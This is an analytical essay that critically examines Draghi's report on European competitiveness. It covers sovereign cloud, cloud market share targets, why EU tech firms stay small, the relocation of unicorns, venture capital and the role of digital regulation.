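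More broadly, Bruegel objects that Draghi starts from too narrow a measure of digital industry, the ICT sector's 5.5% of EU GDP, although digital technology is useful in every sector. This is a little unfair to his diagnosis, because he writes directly after giving the figure that digitalisation plays a key role in all industries. The criticism applies better to his proposals, which lean towards telecoms networks, chips and data centres. Bruegel thinks EU policy has long favoured hardware in this way, and that this contributed to Europe missing the growth of digital services.

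### Sovereign cloud

For sensitive data, Draghi supports "sovereign cloud" solutions, in which an EU-owned infrastructure provider works with an American hyperscaler to offer its tools but keeps control of the sensitive parts of security and encryption. Draghi considers this second-best because the underlying technology is still foreign and remains open to vulnerabilities that Europeans do not control. He would prefer European technology throughout, but does not think the EU has it.

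Draghi wants a European company between the American provider and its European customers partly to limit US authorities' access to data. The US CLOUD Act lets authorities with a warrant make companies under US jurisdiction hand over customers' data, even if it is stored in Europe. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities. European control of the encryption should reduce this risk, since the American company would have little readable data to hand over.

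The other risk is losing the service, which encryption cannot prevent. The European Commission cites the case of the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who was under American sanctions when a provider suspended services to the prosecutor's office. A European operator running Microsoft's software might keep going for a while after a cut-off, but it would eventually need updates.

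Companies now use "sovereign" much more loosely than Draghi did. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from its other regions and run by EU residents, but Amazon owns it, so it does not fit his definition. In January 2026, six services that the Commission compared cost on average 15% more there than in Amazon's ordinary Frankfurt region. The EU has no agreed definition of the term. According to EUISS, the Commission asked for a strict one in the top level of a planned security certificate, which would require providers to have European headquarters and majority European ownership. The EU had not adopted the certificate by June 2026.

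### The Commission's data and its proposed law

According to the Commission's 2026 assessment, the share of EU companies buying cloud services rose from 18% in 2014 to 53% in 2025, and it is over 80% among large companies. The Dutch Court of Audit found that more than half of the 1,588 cloud services it examined in the central government came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Commission also cites an estimate by Astères, a French consultancy, that EU companies' purchases of cloud software add €264 billion a year to the American economy. That is over four times the market Synergy measures, so the estimate must cover much more than that market, and the two figures are not comparable.

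Draghi recommended a Cloud and AI Development Act, and the Commission proposed one on 3 June 2026. It would speed up data centre construction and set common sovereignty rules for the cloud services that public bodies buy. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as a proposal on 18 November. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects the act to do more to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers move to European alternatives.

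The Commission wants European providers to double their share of the market to 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Their share would have to grow by about 8% a year for nine years. If the market kept growing at 24% a year, their revenue would need to rise by about 34% a year. So far, it has grown only as fast as the market.

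## Why Europe has few large technology firms and why some leave

Draghi finds that Europe's technology industry as a whole is weak, like its cloud providers. In Part A of *The future of European competitiveness*, he writes that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European, and that the EU's share of world technology revenue fell from 22% to 18% between 2013 and 2023, while the American share rose from 30% to 38%. Part A gives no source for these numbers, but other data broadly support them.

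McKinsey's *How has Europe's TMT sector performed compared to the United States* also finds four European companies among the 50 most valuable in technology, media and telecoms, down from 22. The Next Web (2024) names two of Draghi's four, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the software company SAP. *The EU's Critical Tech Gap* (2024), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, counts 11 EU companies among the largest 100.

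The fall from 22 to four probably makes the decline look worse than it was. Europe's share of the industry's market value fell from 30% in 2000 to 7% in 2024, according to *Europe has produced tech champions* (Green, 2026). But in 2000 the dot-com bubble was near its peak, and investors put very high values on telecoms companies, where Europe was strong. Europe also lost ground to countries other than the United States. McKinsey counts 22 American companies in today's top 50, so about half the list is neither American nor European.

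Draghi's other figure, on revenue, is more reliable because revenue is less volatile than share prices. His percentages imply that technology revenue grew about 2.5% a year more slowly in the EU than in the rest of the world. McKinsey's *A slower tech tempo in Europe* puts growth at 4% a year in Europe and 7% elsewhere from 2000 to 2023. The gap is similar, although the periods and industries differ. Europe's technology industry also looks much larger by revenue than by market value.

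Draghi argues that European companies start well enough but then fail to grow. Figures in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Scaling needs scale* fit this view, although the institute did not follow individual companies over time. In 2021–23, the EU had just over half as many start-ups worth less than USD 50 million as the United States did, but only 11% as many worth between USD 0.5 billion and 10 billion.

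### The €100 billion claim

Draghi also writes that no EU company worth over €100 billion has been "set up from scratch in the last fifty years". All six American companies worth over €1 trillion were founded in that period. In a footnote, he defines "from scratch" as starting a new entity, which excludes companies formed through mergers, acquisitions or spin-offs. The claim depends heavily on that definition, as four companies show.

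| Company | Origin | Approximate value in September 2024 | Does it contradict the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | Former IBM employees started it in 1972 | over €200 billion | No, it is two years too old |
| ASML | Philips and ASM International started it as a joint venture in 1984 | over €200 billion | Not if a joint venture counts as a spin-off |
| Inditex | Clothing business from 1963, first Zara shop in 1975, holding company in 1985 | about €150 billion | Yes, unless its history starts in 1963 |
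| Spotify | New company in 2006 | about €60 billion | Not at the time |

Draghi's claim that no EU company set up from scratch in the last fifty years was worth more than €100 billion was narrowly true of technology companies in September 2024. SAP falls just outside the fifty-year period, which is barely long enough to include Microsoft, founded in 1975. Because the claim covers companies of every kind, it also depends on dating Inditex, a fashion company, to 1963. Spotify passed €100 billion in early 2025, within months of the report.

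Leaving out ASML matters most, because ASML shows another way to build a large technology company. Green attributes much of ASML's success to its use of specialised suppliers, such as Zeiss and Trumpf in Germany and Cymer in the United States, while its Japanese rival Nikon tried to develop the technology itself. The Dutch government, the Belgian research centre imec and American national laboratories supported the research, and the chipmakers Samsung, Intel and TSMC put in billions of euros. Green does not mention venture capital. A diagnosis that concentrates on start-ups can miss ASML's route, which may suit a continent with many large industrial companies.

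### How many unicorns left

Draghi writes that 147 unicorns were founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 and that 40 of them have moved their headquarters abroad, which is 27%, though he rounds it up to "close to 30%". The numbers come from *In search of EU unicorns* (2022), by Testa, Compañó and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. According to the paper, 32 of the companies went to the United States, seven to Britain and one to Israel.

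The percentage is wrong, however, because the 40 companies that left are not among the 147. Testa and colleagues describe them as part of the 147 in their summary, and Draghi repeats the error. All 147 have their headquarters in the EU, and the annex that lists them by name includes none of the 40, which are in a separate table. Together the two lists contain 187 companies, of which 40, or 21%, had left.

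Draghi also describes the 147 companies as founded between 2008 and 2021, but that is when they reached a value of USD 1 billion. Of the 40 leavers, 24 started before 2008, one of them in 1990. Some had also reached USD 1 billion before 2008. For example, eBay paid USD 2.6 billion for Skype in 2005. The list of leavers therefore seems to cover a longer period than the list of companies that stayed, so even 21% may be too high. The table of leavers also contains at least one obvious error, a value of USD 550 billion for Playtech, the company that moved to Israel.

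With so few companies, each one changes the result by about half a percentage point. The count also ends in June 2021, during a boom in start-up valuations. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was worth USD 45.6 billion then and USD 6.7 billion a year later. Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that also stayed, went bankrupt in 2025.

Companies that move their headquarters abroad can keep many employees in their home country. UiPath, a software company, moved from Bucharest to New York in 2015 but still had over 700 employees in Romania. Farfetch, an online fashion retailer, moved from Portugal to London and kept over 1,500 employees in Portugal. Companies that keep their headquarters in Europe can also come under foreign ownership. Supercell, a Finnish game maker, counts as having stayed, although the Chinese company Tencent bought it for USD 8.6 billion in 2016. Britain was an EU member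 until 2020, so companies that moved there earlier did not leave the EU at the time.

Still, the traffic is heavily one-way. Testa and colleagues did not find a single American unicorn that had moved to the EU.

The 2021 count is still the one usually cited. The investment firm EQT repeats its "nearly 30 percent" in *€1.2 trillion hidden cost of Europe's tech exodus*. An EQT expert calls the €1.2 trillion a minimum, because the AI company DeepMind alone could be worth close to a trillion dollars. DeepMind is a poor example of a company leaving the EU, because it is British and Google bought it. Much of its present value also comes from a decade of Google's money and computing power.

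### Why companies move

In the foreword to the study by Testa and colleagues, the EU's innovation commissioner attributed all 40 moves to access to finance, but the study did not investigate why companies moved. The best evidence on motives comes from the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026), for which the consultancy EY interviewed founders and executives.

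The bank's report opens by stating that about 10% of EU scale-ups relocate and that around 85% of those go to the United States. The bank credits these figures to Draghi, but they do not appear in his chapter on innovation. A 2024 article in the journal *Research Policy*, which the bank also links to, is a likelier source. An older count, Mind the Bridge's *Scaleup Migration?*, has similar figures: about 14% of European scale-ups had moved their headquarters abroad, 82% of them to the United States.

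If both this and the corrected unicorn count are roughly right, unicorns leave more often than scale-ups in general. Either the most promising companies are the most likely to leave, or leaving helps a company reach a USD 1 billion valuation. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, many of the companies that left might not have succeeded had they stayed.

EY contacted 440 companies in digital technology, biotechnology and clean technology, interviewed 91 and used 71 of the interviews. Of those 71 companies, 55 had gone to the United States, 13 to Britain and three elsewhere. The bank says that the sample is not representative, and there are further reasons for caution:

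- Some of the companies had never moved. EU founders had started them abroad.
- EY found some candidates through Y Combinator, an American start-up investor that requires companies to incorporate in the United States or one of a few other places. This could make pressure from investors look more common than it is.
- EY did not interview a comparison group of companies that stayed, so the study can't show whether they faced the same obstacles.

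The main reasons founders gave for moving were access to customers and investment. The United States offers one large market, and its corporate customers are readier to try new technology. American investors invest larger sums and often prefer or require companies to be American. In 11 cases, investors had explicitly asked for the move. Founders also mentioned regulation, a shortage of experienced salespeople in Europe and European investors' fear of risk.

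All the companies moved only in part, keeping their research and engineering in the EU, where founders considered technical staff good and affordable. In what founders call a "flip", many companies set up a new parent company, typically in the US state of Delaware, and made the European company its subsidiary. Most then hired American salespeople, and one or more founders moved to the US for a while. In a few cases the American parent was little more than a shell, and the core business stayed in the EU.

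When these firms move, Europe loses mainly legal control, sales jobs and perhaps future profits, rather than laboratories. Nobody knows how large the loss is, and the bank calls for more research on how the moves affect jobs, tax revenue and innovation.

### Customers or capital

Draghi reports that the EU raises only 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the United States and 40% for China. The EU's share is undoubtedly small, but the exact figures are questionable because they leave only 3% for the rest of the world, including Britain, Israel and India.

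Draghi argues that because the Single Market is fragmented, a company that expands in Europe has weaker prospects than one that expands in America. It therefore needs less finance, and European funds stay small because they have less to invest in. For this reason, he does not think a shortage of money is the root of the problem.

Marques (2025), in *Europe's €19.3 Trillion Capital Shortfall*, looks instead at the supply of money. He estimates that in 2023 Europe was short of €19.7 trillion in retirement savings and €19.3 trillion in stock market value. Both shortfalls could hold back start-ups, because pension funds are important investors in American venture capital and venture funds need a stock market or a corporate buyer to sell their shares. The stock market gap may be smaller than Marques's total suggests, however. According to data EQT cites, companies raised USD 51.1 billion by listing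 on EU exchanges in 2025 and USD 74.2 billion on American ones.

Some evidence from Gros supports Draghi. EU companies supply 22% of corporate venture capital, the money established companies invest in start-ups, but EU start-ups receive only 9%. Even if all of that 9% came from EU companies, they would still be investing more than half of their venture capital outside the EU. Large European companies evidently have money for start-ups but find more that they want to invest in elsewhere.

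American funds also invested some €51 billion in European companies in 2021, according to the foreword to Testa and colleagues' study, and the main funds had opened European offices. Good European companies can therefore get foreign money without moving, though accounts from founders interviewed by EY show that the money often comes with conditions.

EU unicorns had raised an average of €125 million before reaching a valuation of USD 1 billion, not much less than the €138 million that American ones had raised. They took ten years to get there, against eight in the United States. Testa and colleagues interpret their data as a sign that American start-ups have better access to capital, but these figures don't settle the question because they cover only companies that succeeded. If a lack of capital holds Europe back, the evidence would be among companies that ran out of money before reaching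 that valuation.

How companies relocate is better evidence of why they leave. A company that needed only American money could register a parent company in Delaware and keep all its staff in Europe. Most of the companies in EY's study also hired salespeople in the United States, which suggests that they wanted American customers too. This partly supports Draghi's emphasis on markets, but even a perfectly unified Single Market would not make European companies as willing as American ones to buy unproven technology.

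More venture capital would probably help, but it is unlikely to be enough. SwissCore's *Unicorns and lower-valued startups in Europe* summarises a later Joint Research Centre report that compared unicorns with less valuable start-ups and questioned whether venture capital alone can produce more unicorns. Green writes that venture capital investment in European start-ups already nearly quadrupled between 2015 and 2025.

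### Regulation

Draghi blames much of this on regulation. He counts around 100 technology-focused EU laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. In his view, only larger companies, which are often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and young companies may choose not to operate in the EU.

The counts of laws and regulators don't measure how heavy the burden is. The 270 regulators average ten per member state, and a typical start-up would deal with only a few of them. Not every EU law adds to the burden, since one common rule can replace 27 national ones. Green gives the example of GSM, the mobile phone standard that European companies and governments developed together in the 1980s and 1990s. It gave Nokia and Ericsson a unified home market while American companies fought over rival standards.

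Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that digital laws are not the main reason for Europe's lag. She points to the fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and Europe's failure to attract enough skilled migrants. The founders in EY's study also complained about markets, capital and immigration rules, but they did not give bankruptcy law as a reason for moving.

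The timing supports Bradford. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act entered into force only in August 2024. Europe's technology companies had been losing ground since 2000, and many of the best-known departures, including Skype's and UiPath's, came before either law applied. EY looked for companies that moved between 2010 and 2024, so any influence the AI Act had on those moves would have come almost entirely through founders' expectations of it.

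Testa and colleagues count 21 unicorns in Sweden, 23 in France and three in Italy, although Sweden has only about 10 million people, compared with 68 million in France and 59 million in Italy. The same EU digital laws apply in all three countries, so those laws are unlikely to explain the differences between them.

Those who blame regulation reply first that companies complain about it. Draghi cites a survey in which more than 60% of EU companies called regulation an obstacle to investment. Founders told EY that the AI Act slows experiments, and that the GDPR brings legal uncertainty, high costs and the risk of steep fines for minor mistakes. EY did not check these opinions, but they come from founders who decided to move.

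A count of departures also misses companies that regulation stops from starting or growing. If compliance costs do harm mainly in this way, the dates of famous relocations are irrelevant. This objection is fair, but such harm is hard to measure.

Many of the complaints concern ordinary national law rather than digital law. Founders mentioned monthly tax filings in Germany, compulsory notary visits to issue shares, and the cost of dismissing staff. Dismissal costs are especially hard on start-ups, which often have to change direction and replace part of their team. When failure is expensive, a risky project needs a higher expected return to be worth trying.

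Sweden's success may even partly support this view. Green cites research suggesting that the Nordic countries, the Netherlands and Estonia add fewer national requirements when they put EU rules into practice. He also credits their technical education, early broadband and digital public services, so lighter rules are only one possible cause. But the case against 27 different sets of national rules is stronger than the case against the GDPR or the AI Act, and Bradford and Draghi agree that fragmentation is harmful.
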